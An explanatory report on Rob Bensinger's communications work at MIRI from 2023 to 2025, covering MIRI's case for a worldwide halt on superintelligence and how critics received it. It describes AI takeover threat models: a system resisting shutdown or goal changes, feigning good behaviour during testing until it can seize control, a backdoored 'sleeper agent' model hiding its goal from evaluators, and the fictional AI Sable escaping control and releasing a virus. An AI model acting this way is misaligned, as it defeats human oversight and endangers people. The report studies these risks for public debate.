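# Rob Bensinger and MIRI's turn to public communication and policy, 2023–2025

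## How did MIRI turn from research to public communication, and what was Bensinger's job in it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argues that superintelligent AI would by default cause human extinction. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including science, economics and strategy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI with roughly the breadth and ability of a human mind. MIRI became known for its research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, even in situations they did not foresee. In 2023 it began to prioritize public communication and policy over that research.

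Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, and his views still strongly influence its strategy. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, led it until 2023. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, he was the main author of most of its technical agenda on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would behave. The two wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. A free online supplement extends its chapters and answers common objections. Rob Bensinger is a long-standing member of MIRI's communications staff. Most of his longer public arguments appeared on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and it is a major source of money and staff for AI safety. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder close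 to the movement.

### The loss of hope in research

MIRI had changed direction before. According to its January strategy update (MIRI, 2024), its founders first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brought greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. It made agent foundations research its top priority in 2013 and began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017.

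In December 2020 Soares wrote that this last programme had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing mainly on it. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its background views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone, and in 2022 he set out his reasons in the essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". MIRI thought that most of the field, including its own researchers, had made little progress on the core difficulties. Bensinger basically agreed with Yudkowsky's picture, but he posted some reasons not to be maximally pessimistic because he saw readers treating "very dire" as "hopeless".

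MIRI did not move straight from despair about research to a public campaign. For a long time, the prevailing view inside MIRI was that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite other people and make them develop it faster. A staff member who had joined too late to share that view described it in the comments on MIRI's leadership announcement (MIRI, 2023). This person wrote that many colleagues had since dropped it because AI development had already drawn so much energy and attention that silence could no longer help.

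Another staff comment in the same discussion gives a rough chronology. Public calls to stop building towards AGI began in the spring of 2022, and MIRI had joined them by late December, mostly on general principle and for lack of better ideas. Its optimism about policy "mostly came later, in 2023".

### The reception in 2023

In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March TIME magazine ran his article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce advanced AI models, under an enforceable international agreement. According to MIRI, the article was TIME's most visited page for a week.

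In it, Yudkowsky wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a phrase that gave critics an easy target. When a LessWrong reader asked about this in October, Gretta Duleba, by then MIRI's communications manager, said she was comfortable calling the wording a mistake. She said MIRI had not foreseen how people would take it and would probably have reworked it to make it clearer. She had helped edit the draft before joining the staff, and accepted as much of the blame as anyone. She did not withdraw the idea that a treaty might need to be backed by force.

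The general response was nevertheless more favorable than MIRI had expected. Its staff were used to failing to persuade people in the technology industry, and had assumed that everyone else would react the same way. Seven months of media appearances and polling changed their minds. Anyone could now try GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, and a staff member commented under MIRI's announcement that AGI no longer felt like far-flung science fiction to the public. GPT-4 and its predecessor had also impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected, which made the problem look more urgent as well as easier to explain.

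Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, also spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking those present for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe. This was good evidence that powerful people would now listen, but weaker evidence that they would support a worldwide moratorium. Page views at TIME don't show whether readers agreed, either. Bourgon himself wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

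This led to a change of leadership. Bourgon had run MIRI's daily business for years as chief operating officer. He took over from Soares on trial in February 2023 and officially in June, and MIRI announced the change in October. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. Soares wrote that his morale had been low, that he had seen few hopeful paths, and that Bourgon was better placed to use the new political openings. Bourgon added that Soares and Yudkowsky had shown their despair openly, which had been hard on the staff. Duleba, a former Google engineering manager who had since worked as a relationship counsellor, came in to lead communications, and Lisa Thiergart came in to manage research.

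MIRI's legal status also pushed it towards the general public. As a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, it can spend only a limited share of its budget, including salaried staff time, on policy work. Duleba therefore thought a separate policy division unlikely and preferred to advise allied groups such as the Center for AI Policy. One reader pointed out that MIRI could set up a sister organisation under a different tax status. Dealing directly with policymakers was also well outside the expertise of MIRI's staff. MIRI had enough money to change direction without first persuading donors. It held about $20 million in October 2023, after large cryptocurrency donations two years earlier, and its yearly spending from 2019 on ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million (MIRI, 2024).

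### The plans of 2024

Bourgon's strategy update of January 2024 made policy MIRI's first priority. The goal was to raise the chance that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands far better what it is doing. MIRI has asked for this halt ever since, in the form of an enforced international agreement. Communication came second, as a means to that goal. Research continued, some of it now in support of policy and communication, and Bourgon expected it to rank below both.

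As a fallback, MIRI proposed an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if governments later decide to. Both plans need some form of compute monitoring, meaning that governments track the advanced chips and data centres used to train AI. MIRI thought that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, and Soares suggested that humanity improve its own minds first and then return to the problem. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, and one person said 52.

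Thiergart, the new head of research, dissented in a footnote to the same update. She accepted a short push on communications but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term. She thought it was more important to give scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies stronger technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, than to give the public philosophical ones. She also expected influencing the companies to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years.

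Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-time participant on LessWrong, objected to the plan on different grounds. Yudkowsky had said that present-day institutions could not tell real alignment work from bogus work. In the discussion of the MIRI (2024) update, Dai asked why MIRI would then rest its public case on the claim that alignment is hard, since policymakers would be equally unable to check that. Dai added that if the next few years brought progress, or something that looked like progress, MIRI would lose the credibility to warn about anything else. A member of MIRI's staff answered that its case had other parts, and that policymakers could at least verify that the problem was unsolved and that experts disagreed about how to solve it. This answers Dai's first point fairly well. MIRI's side replied to the second that an organisation that turns out to be wrong ought to lose credibility,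 which is honest but does not reduce the risk.

In May Duleba published the communications strategy, which said that MIRI's objective was now to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, worldwide (MIRI, 2024). Lawmakers routinely compromise, and she feared that this would weaken any serious bill until it was useless. She argued that they would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. The main audience was therefore policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially those with a background in national security, and then the voters they have to please. MIRI also wanted to keep talking to technical readers, because only they could test its arguments properly.

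Duleba planned to produce lasting material first: a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. Social media and interviews would bring people to it. MIRI would leave protests and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to others, and it wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already a bottleneck. Meanwhile, MIRI's older research shrank. It announced in its newsletter that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 to work independently. A new technical governance team took up research on how a halt might work.

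### Blunt speech

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She declined, partly because many other groups were already being diplomatic while agreeing with MIRI in private. At the end of 2024 a new colleague named Mitch, until recently a high school English teacher, described MIRI's rules for communication in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. Staff should sound exactly as alarmed as they are, avoid arguments they know to be weak, and label their guesses as guesses. They should never ask for more than they want as a bargaining move, or for less as a first step, so if MIRI asks for a halt that might last decades, that is what it wants. Mitch admitted that these standards slowed the work. The staff also worried that readers might take engaging prose for salesmanship and discount it.

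Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, replied that such bluntness could damage the credibility MIRI was trying to protect. He argued that saying everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence claims more than experts collectively know, and that the fact that they disagree would alarm people enough. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered that the claim requires only that companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, not that alignment is hard. The employee added that MIRI speaks for itself and has never offered to represent a consensus, and that "we're really not sure" would be a dishonest message from people who are sure. Herd conceded that he had probably exaggerated MIRI's tone, but he still thought its leaders were far too sure.

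Herd had earlier made a separate complaint, in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, that MIRI spent too little effort talking to other alignment researchers. He found MIRI's basic argument compelling. According to that argument, people will build AI that pursues goals on its own, those goals will not match human ones closely enough, and the misaligned systems will seize control from humans, whether or not humans go extinct. The argument applies whether AI grows from human level to superintelligence gradually (a soft takeoff) or suddenly (a hard one). But experienced researchers such as Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah knew the argument and thought the danger was much lower. Herd feared that if the two camps contradicted each other in public, outsiders would ignore both.

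The discussion beneath his post soon moved on to his own alignment proposal. MIRI had conceded part of the point a year before. In October 2023, a member of its communications staff wrote that MIRI had not been good at explaining its research, partly because it had deliberately kept the work secret, and that doing better was not the current priority. But MIRI had debated Christiano and Shah publicly and at great length in 2021 and early 2022, and Bensinger prepared much of that debate for readers.

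### Bensinger's place in it

Bensinger had been doing this sort of work for years. Around 2016, when Bourgon became chief operating officer, MIRI moved him from head of communications to research communications manager and recommended him as the contact for general questions. For the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he posted edited transcripts of long exchanges between Yudkowsky and other researchers, and took part in one himself. In December 2022 he published two essays about AI companies. In one, he wrote up a point that Yudkowsky wanted to broadcast. He wrote most of the other from Soares's notes because, he explained at the top, Soares lacked the time to write it all himself.

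Bensinger's job looked much the same after the change. Duleba named him among the people she would work with on her team, and thanked him and Bourgon for helping to write and edit the leadership announcement. Bourgon credited him and five others with thoughts that helped the January update. In April 2024 Harlan Stewart joined the team to work with him on the newsletter and other projects. Bensinger posted MIRI's end-of-year update that December, and Longterm Wiki's *MIRI Updates* lists him as a co-author of the newsletter as late as March 2026. These credits show that he was a writer and editor close to the leadership, but not that he helped set the strategy, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky were in charge of.

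The change seems to have raised the standing of his work within MIRI more than it altered the work. Communication had supported the institute's research, and now became one of its two main activities, with a larger staff and a manager hired from outside. His subjects shifted somewhat towards policy. In June 2024 he answered Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to win the race to superintelligence, by proposing an international alliance to halt it. But he had published his essays on why he expected AI to end in disaster in April and May 2023, weeks after the TIME article and months before Duleba's team was announced. They appeared on LessWrong, for much the same readers as before, and his profile there carries a notice that his posts give his own views and not necessarily his employer's, "though we agree about an awful lot".

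## What case for halting AI development did Bensinger put in writing?

Bensinger's essays from spring 2023 are much more about the danger than about what governments should do. The main one, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023), grew out of a Twitter thread. He had been sending people to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", but that essay was long and focused on technical problems, and he wanted a text that covered "the basics". His essay gives ten reasons, which can be summarized in four steps.

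Bensinger started from AI that can match smart humans across the hard sciences. He expected such AI to overtake human scientists immediately or very soon afterward, because human brains did not evolve to do science, hold few things in working memory, and can't be enlarged by adding hardware. He argued that an advantage on any one of these points might be enough to put AI far ahead, and that AI would stay near human level while society adapted only if its abilities fell within a narrow range.

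Bensinger next argued that the danger lies in plans rather than in malice or self-awareness. He considered all the written plans that would achieve a technology far beyond present abilities, such as software that runs a fast copy of a human brain. Carrying out one picked at random, he argued, would very probably kill everyone, because hard goals are easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals, and humans both use up resources and could build a rival AI.

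He then argued that current AI training methods produce something closer to a random plan than to the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. Human decency, he said, depends on complicated brain machinery that nobody knows how to reproduce. Finally, he argued that nobody knows how to align such a system. Developers can train its behaviour but cannot inspect its goals, complex software usually fails in ways its makers did not expect, and few people were taking the problem seriously. He thought each difficulty could be overcome on its own, but that together they left humanity in "a very dark situation".

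Bensinger thought AGI could well be 5 or 15 years away, and probably not 50 or 150. He wrote that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned it was 200 years away. The 2023 essays connect to his later case for a halt because a halt is meant to provide the missing time.

Bensinger copied two hostile replies from Twitter into the comments beneath *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called it a terrible way to introduce the subject. Ngo's central worry was AI agents that try to achieve goals, but Bensinger had listed talk of "agents" under misconceptions. Quintin Pope, another researcher, criticized the comparison with random plans. Pope wrote that training does not pick at random from all the networks that perform well, and that networks trained on human data pick up somewhat human ways of learning. One reader answered that AI would still differ from people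 far more than people differ from each other, and that the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects things to go well. Pope's objection means that the random plan is only an illustration and can't establish a probability of disaster, though it doesn't show that AI will be safe. Another reader pointed out that Bensinger's arguments about speed mostly show how far AI could exceed human ability, not how fast it will do so.

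The philosopher David Chalmers wanted an argument with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger responded in May with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, but warned that nobody's real reason for expecting ruin was a neat deduction. He wrote that people had come to expect it from many separate observations, and that different observations had mattered most to different people. This is probably true, but it makes the view hard to test, because a critic who refutes one premise may not have addressed any of the reasons people hold the view.

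In December 2023 Bensinger tried to chart the disagreement over AI with "AI Views Snapshots", an image with questions that people could fill in with their own answers and probabilities. He thought that arguments on Twitter had become about who was a "doomer" and who was an "accelerationist", and that they would go better if people discussed concrete claims. He filled in a copy himself.

### The five claims of *The Problem*

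Bensinger's fullest statement of the case is *The Problem*, which MIRI published on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August, a month before the book came out. According to a footnote, he was its main writer and Mitchell Howe made major contributions throughout. They wrote it independently of the book. Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it, and Duleba oversaw the project. It uses "we" and gives MIRI's official position.

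The case begins with the claim that AI progress need not stop at human level. Within a year, Go AIs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The birth canal limited the size of human brains, but connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times the computing power. An AI could also improve its own design, and the improved version could then improve itself further.

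Second, superintelligence would very probably behave as if it had goals. Stockfish, the leading chess program, for example, has no feelings about chess but finds ways around obstacles to winning. Long and difficult projects in a changing world require the same persistence, and AI companies are trying to build it into their systems because it is useful. But people can also be obstacles. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off or gives it a different goal, so a capable system would tend to prevent both, even without an instinct for survival.

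Third, these goals would very probably be the wrong ones. Engineers build a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts a network until its outputs score well, rather than by designing it piece by piece, and they can't read off what goals the network has learned. *The Problem* distinguishes outer alignment (choosing a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligence) from inner alignment (getting any chosen goal into it at all), and treats inner alignment as the more basic difficulty. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, yet they ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until the invention of junk food. In the same way, AI might learn goals that match its developers' wishes in training but diverge from them later.

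Testing would not reliably reveal this, because a system clever enough to take over would also be clever enough to behave well until it could. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which a model concealed instructions during evaluation. The researchers had planted those instructions, so the experiment shows that safety checks can miss a hidden goal, but not that ordinary training produces one.

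*The Problem* is also critical of the people working on alignment. OpenAI announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, after mass resignations. It argues that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail, because too few experts can tell a good solution from a fatal one and the rest have strong incentives to oversell their ideas.

The fourth claim is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. It would have uses for the air, water, sunlight and land that people need to live, and it would have reason to remove anyone who could build a competitor. *The Problem* compares a superintelligence, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments would slow them down, but they could run fewer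 by planning more carefully, as the designers of space probes do. Some economists' reasoning suggests that a stronger party still gains by trading with a weaker one, but *The Problem* responds that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue.

On these grounds, *The Problem* reports that MIRI's research leaders would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond soon and aggressively. This figure is a judgement, not the result of a calculation. *The Problem* also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who at different times put the risk at 10% within twenty years and at more than 50%.

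The last claim is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still avert catastrophe. This would mean an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what is needed to build it, at least until scientists agree that it can be done safely, which might take several generations of researchers. Rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough, since the danger is the same whoever builds it. As a first step, *The Problem* calls for the "off switch" that MIRI had proposed in 2024. Governments would identify the relevant companies, track the hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and decide in advance who can order a shutdown and how. This system could also deal with smaller accidents, such as a flood of false information from bots during a health emergency, so it might win support from people who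 reject a full ban.

### Does a gradual takeoff change the argument?

The best criticism came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. *The Problem* says that AI vastly outstrips any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, "or very soon afterwards". Greenblatt replied in the comments that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming. A defender of the essay agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic", and put the time from playing at all to far surpassing every human at about eight years for Go programs and about forty for chess programs.

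The Redwood side thought this was a flaw in the argument itself. In their view, if AI stays near human level for a few years, people will see the danger coming. They could study misaligned systems that are still too weak to take over, and could use AI to do alignment research. One critic estimated that a three-year window would make a takeover about three times less likely, but still put the overall risk at around 35%. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris complained that an argument without those years is missing important steps, even if its conclusion is right. A contributor to *The Problem* answered that general readers do not raise this objection, and that the piece was an "opening argument". The strongest counterarguments would go into a much longer resource, which already ran to 200,000 words.

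Yudkowsky gave a more substantial reply, using the analogy of raising a dragon in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, it will one day be able to burn the city down, and everything its owners know about controlling it will come from before it could. He then supposed that two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. Careful people notice twelve early and work out another six in advance, which leaves six surprises. In his example, everyone dies if a third of their solutions fail against those six.

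Shlegeris accepted that some risk is unavoidable, but denied that Yudkowsky had shown the solutions would probably fail. He argued that whether a solution still works depends on which conditions change. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia, and machine learning does not normally change in many large ways at once. He added that if AI began to plot long before it could win, researchers would have time to find out what stops it. Another reader objected that safety measures can back each other up, so it might be enough for two thirds of them to work.

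Yudkowsky is right that gradual progress still leaves an untested step. His figure of two dozen changes is invented, however, and a risk above 90% requires the step to fail nearly every time. *The Problem* doesn't show that it would, which is a serious gap. But a critic who puts the probability of a takeover at 35% has hardly made a case for continuing AI development.

*Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) called the essay a "mostly good introduction" to the dangers of AI. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, from August 2025, accused it of a fallacy of probability. Its example is an argument that a stranger probably has more than a million children, because the number of children is a whole number that fits in 32 bits and almost all such numbers are above a million. The argument ignores what we know about families. The same worry applies to the step from "most possible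 goals would be very bad for us" to "the goals of a trained AI would be very bad for us", and it is close to Pope's objection of 2023. Counting possible goals can't justify that step, so *The Problem* has to support it with its account of how training goes wrong.

### A ban against a race

In June 2024, Bensinger had explained in *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* why he thought a ban was more realistic than trying to build superintelligence safely. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay predicted that the American government would take over the leading AI companies and race to superintelligence ahead of China. Bensinger agreed with much of it. Both men thought that superintelligence was perhaps 5 to 15 years away, that it could kill everyone, and that the companies were not taking this seriously. They disagreed about whether anyone could control it in time. Bensinger compared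 superintelligence to a doomsday device that destroys its builder along with everyone else, so a country would gain nothing by winning the race.

In the comments, Bensinger gave three reasons why racing was less workable than a ban. Racing needs major scientific breakthroughs very quickly, some of them for problems nobody has discovered yet. Those breakthroughs have to come from a field that has moved slowly. And a huge government bureaucracy, in which many people will misunderstand the subject, has to act with extreme precision. He likened this to opening a thirty-digit combination lock within a handful of years. A ban, he argued, requires governments to lean hard towards "no" on a yes-or-no question, and they ban things all the time and could even overreact without ruining the plan.

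His evidence for the second reason was thin. He wrote that forecasters had been surprised by how slowly AI safety and robustness had progressed. A reader traced this claim to its probable source, a forecasting contest in which only one of four benchmarks measured robustness. Forecasters had expected a score of 70.4% on that benchmark, and the actual score was 66.6%. On a mathematics benchmark, they had expected 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. So AI abilities did far exceed expectations in the contest, but robustness fell only slightly short of them.

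The most common objection was that rivals would not cooperate. Aschenbrenner had called a safety treaty fanciful because either side could break out of it too easily. One commenter described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. A government might believe that superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of giving world domination to whoever builds it first. If it expects its rival to build, it will build too. Bensinger replied that governments need to understand far less to be frightened of superintelligence than to align it, so Aschenbrenner was asking more of them than Bensinger was. That is a good answer to Aschenbrenner, whose plan also depends on officials grasping the danger, but it does not address officials who think the danger is moderate and the prize enormous.

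Bensinger also thought that China's leaders had a "remarkably small" appetite for AGI and would worry more about losing a race than look forward to winning one. He gave no source for this, and the claim was about China in mid-2024. Another commenter thought the United States would be harder to persuade than China. A third wanted the United States to act first by setting up a national commission that could ban dangerous training runs, because China would not trust a negotiator whose own country was still building AI.

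Enforcement raised separate questions about how inspectors would find a secret project, who would run and pay for the international body, and what would happen if the United States and China disagreed. Bensinger's fallback proposal, which addresses some of these questions, would have governments confine frontier development to a few large computing sites under common monitoring, treat all signatories alike and allow no exceptions for themselves. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon discussed similar tools, including chip tracking and inspections, and precedents such as the control of nuclear and chemical weapons.

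The hardest objection to answer is that a ban may push research towards methods that need less computing power. One commenter predicted something like the war on drugs, with prohibited work becoming hidden and more dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a ban would create this pressure and that a pause is not a permanent solution. He thought that with luck and good laws it might gain humanity "quite a few decades", which it should use to enhance human abilities and perhaps to solve alignment. But he had also argued, against Aschenbrenner, that superintelligence might take much less computing power than expected, in which case America could not keep its monopoly. That would also make a ban harder to enforce. A ban avoids the need for quick breakthroughs, but governments would have to enforce it for decades while superintelligence became easier to build, which is more than they manage with ordinary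 prohibitions.

A halt matters more to Bensinger because of his view of his own field. He wrote that alignment researchers, as a group, had so far "mainly had the effect of shortening timelines". Some of their work had sped up progress towards AGI, and some had given the companies a justification for competing harder. He still wanted the research to continue, as one option among several. He did not estimate the size of the effect, which would be difficult to separate from everything else speeding up AI. If he is right, funding more alignment research during a race could do harm, and the generations of research that *The Problem* calls for can only be done safely once a halt is in place.

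### The halt in late 2026

No worldwide ban exists in late 2026, but the weaker idea of slowing down has gained support, including from some AI companies. The Associated Press (September 2026), in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", reported that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies over their leaders' public support for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could hold safety talks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also wants such an exemption. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he calls it the easiest first step, to be followed by similar talks with China and physical preparations for monitoring and verification.

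These proposals overlap with the "off switch", but they don't show that MIRI or Bensinger brought them about. They also fall well short of what he asked for, since companies that agree to slow down are still building superintelligence. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds that he predicted computing and energy better than politics. He expected a security clampdown, but commercial deals and looser export controls came instead. This supports Bensinger's doubt that Washington would run a disciplined national project. It counts equally against Bensinger's own plan, which needs governments to control the same chips much more tightly.

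## How was the book promoted and received?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die.

The first of the book's three parts covers much the same ground as *The Problem*. The second follows a fictional AI called Sable as it escapes its makers' control, gathers power and releases a virus. The virus seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and Sable knows people will need its help to cure them. The authors stress that they are not predicting this story, only that a superintelligence would have many ways to win. In the third part they ask for the same worldwide ban as *The Problem*, with a very low limit on chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of eight of the most advanced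 AI chips of 2024 would have to accept international monitoring. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might be exempt.

### Advance orders and famous names

Soares thought that making the bestseller lists would help draw national attention to the subject, so MIRI asked its supporters to preorder the book. Those who preordered could attend two online events, a conversation between Soares and the blogger Tim Urban in August and a question session with both authors in September. MIRI also held a competition for advertisement designs. Bourgon told supporters that buying five or ten copies for friends and family was fine, but that nobody should buy books just to inflate the sales figures. One LessWrong reader, citing a question session, put preorders at about 5,000 and thought another 20,000 would take the book to number one.

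MIRI also sent out advance copies to seek endorsements. Bourgon announced the results in June, in MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He had expected few people to endorse a book with such a blunt title, and the response from former national security officials surprised him most.

The endorsers agreed with the book to different degrees. Jon Wolfsthal, who advised the Obama White House on nuclear security, went furthest and found the case for near-certain human annihilation compelling. Ben Bernanke, the Nobel laureate and former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended the book as an account of risks that advanced AI "could pose". Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that readers could find it thought-provoking without agreeing with its predictions or prescriptions. Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star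 general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said he doubted AI was on course to cause extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. The final collection of endorsements, *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes the actor Patton Oswalt's view that it is "too late to stop" AI, which is the opposite of the book's position.

Readers of the LessWrong copy of *New Endorsements* asked how much the endorsements proved. One argued that a publisher can approach a great many people and print only the praise. Another was surprised to see the computer security expert Bruce Schneier on the list, because he had written in 2023 that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. Someone from MIRI replied that, apart from known allies, the organization had mostly chosen people whose support would be useful, and had expected several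 of them to dislike the book.

Soares reported in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that MIRI had approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Most emails to celebrities whom nobody at MIRI knew went unanswered, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Personal connections worked much better. Someone in MIRI's circle had a childhood friend whose father was a well-connected economist, and Bernanke received the book through that friend. The endorsements are decent evidence that respected people will now discuss extinction in public, but little evidence about whether the argument is right.

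Soares used the endorsements to argue for blunter speech. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, to say openly that AI could kill everyone. One drafter thought the veto proved him wrong, because the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industry regulation, since nobody who expected extinction would ask only for annual safety reports. He admitted the veto fitted both views. The same drafter later told him that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their sense of what people in Washington would say, but that bluntness working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023.

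Bensinger's documented part in promoting the book is modest. His name is on MIRI's blog post announcing it, and he and Harlan Stewart signed the MIRI newsletter, sent out under the book's title, that promoted the events and listed the endorsers. On LessWrong, someone involved in the campaign told a reader who wanted to reach the Pope to "coordinate with Rob Bensinger", so he probably also helped to approach possible endorsers.

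He also worked on the online supplement. MIRI credits its assembly to "a herculean effort from Mitch, Rob, and the rest of the MIRI communications team", with help from the technical governance team on a draft treaty. "Rob" is almost certainly Bensinger, and "Mitch" is almost certainly Mitchell Howe, who had worked with him on *The Problem*. It's unclear from the credit who wrote which pages, or whether "assembled" means written or edited.

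### The press

Newspaper and magazine critics disagreed sharply about the book. Tom Whipple, the science editor of The Times, found the authors' claims credible and could only hope they were wrong. David Shariatmadari wrote in The Guardian that anyone who cares about the future should read their arguments. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Critics also disagreed about the prose. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the book "extremely readable" but its argument "fatally flawed". A review in Transformer, a newsletter about AI, welcomed the warning but called the book "a chore to read".

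Many of these are verdicts rather than arguments. Steven Levy did give a reason in Wired. He thought the authors' plan for preventing disaster was even less likely to happen than the disaster. That is a fair worry about the plan, but governments being unlikely to act doesn't reduce the danger. Adam Becker complained in The Atlantic that the authors had not made a scientific case based on evidence, and specialists made the same complaint in more detail.

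### Readers who knew the argument

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for years, wrote the most useful review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, for The Argument. She accepted that a superintelligence with goals of its own could destroy humanity, and compared plans to contain one with five-year-olds plotting to steal cookies. But she thought the authors barely defended two of their premises. One is that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions brilliantly without also giving it long-term goals. The other is that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense. She was uncertain, both before and after reading the book, whether developers could shape an AI's goals well enough to keep people safe.

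Piper's first objection is weaker than it looks because, as she says herself, the companies are trying to build AI employees that act independently. The second is stronger, since it resembles the Redwood researchers' point about gradual progress, and Piper thought a sudden leap to superintelligence was the weakest part of the book's case. She also found it exasperating to search the online notes for missing steps. Such notes can answer a specialist's objection, but someone who reads only the book won't see the answer. Although she rejected part of the argument, Piper agreed with much of its conclusion and thought it outrageous that companies were trying to build superintelligence at all.

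Clara Collier, writing in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, asked why the argument had changed so little. Around 2008, Yudkowsky expected programmers to write advanced AI by hand and saw little promise in neural networks. Companies now train neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing, which might give AI something like human values, yet his conclusion is the same. A MIRI employee, answering in a personal capacity, said the argument had never depended on how AI was built. The employee argued that any system able to do what people want from superintelligence would be very hard to make safe, and that neural networks are even harder because their makers understand them less.

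That answer is consistent, but if almost any kind of AI leads to the same conclusion, it is hard to say what evidence could count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this criticism in November. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and begin by noting that their critics think this work will destroy the world. They treat the book as the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom, and object that it offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They have a commercial interest in the answer, but Piper and Collier don't, and both found similar gaps. The employee's best reply was that models already deceive people and exploit flaws in their instructions, as MIRI had long predicted. This is evidence of misaligned behaviour, but it supports the claim that AI is hard to control much better than the claim that everyone will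 die.

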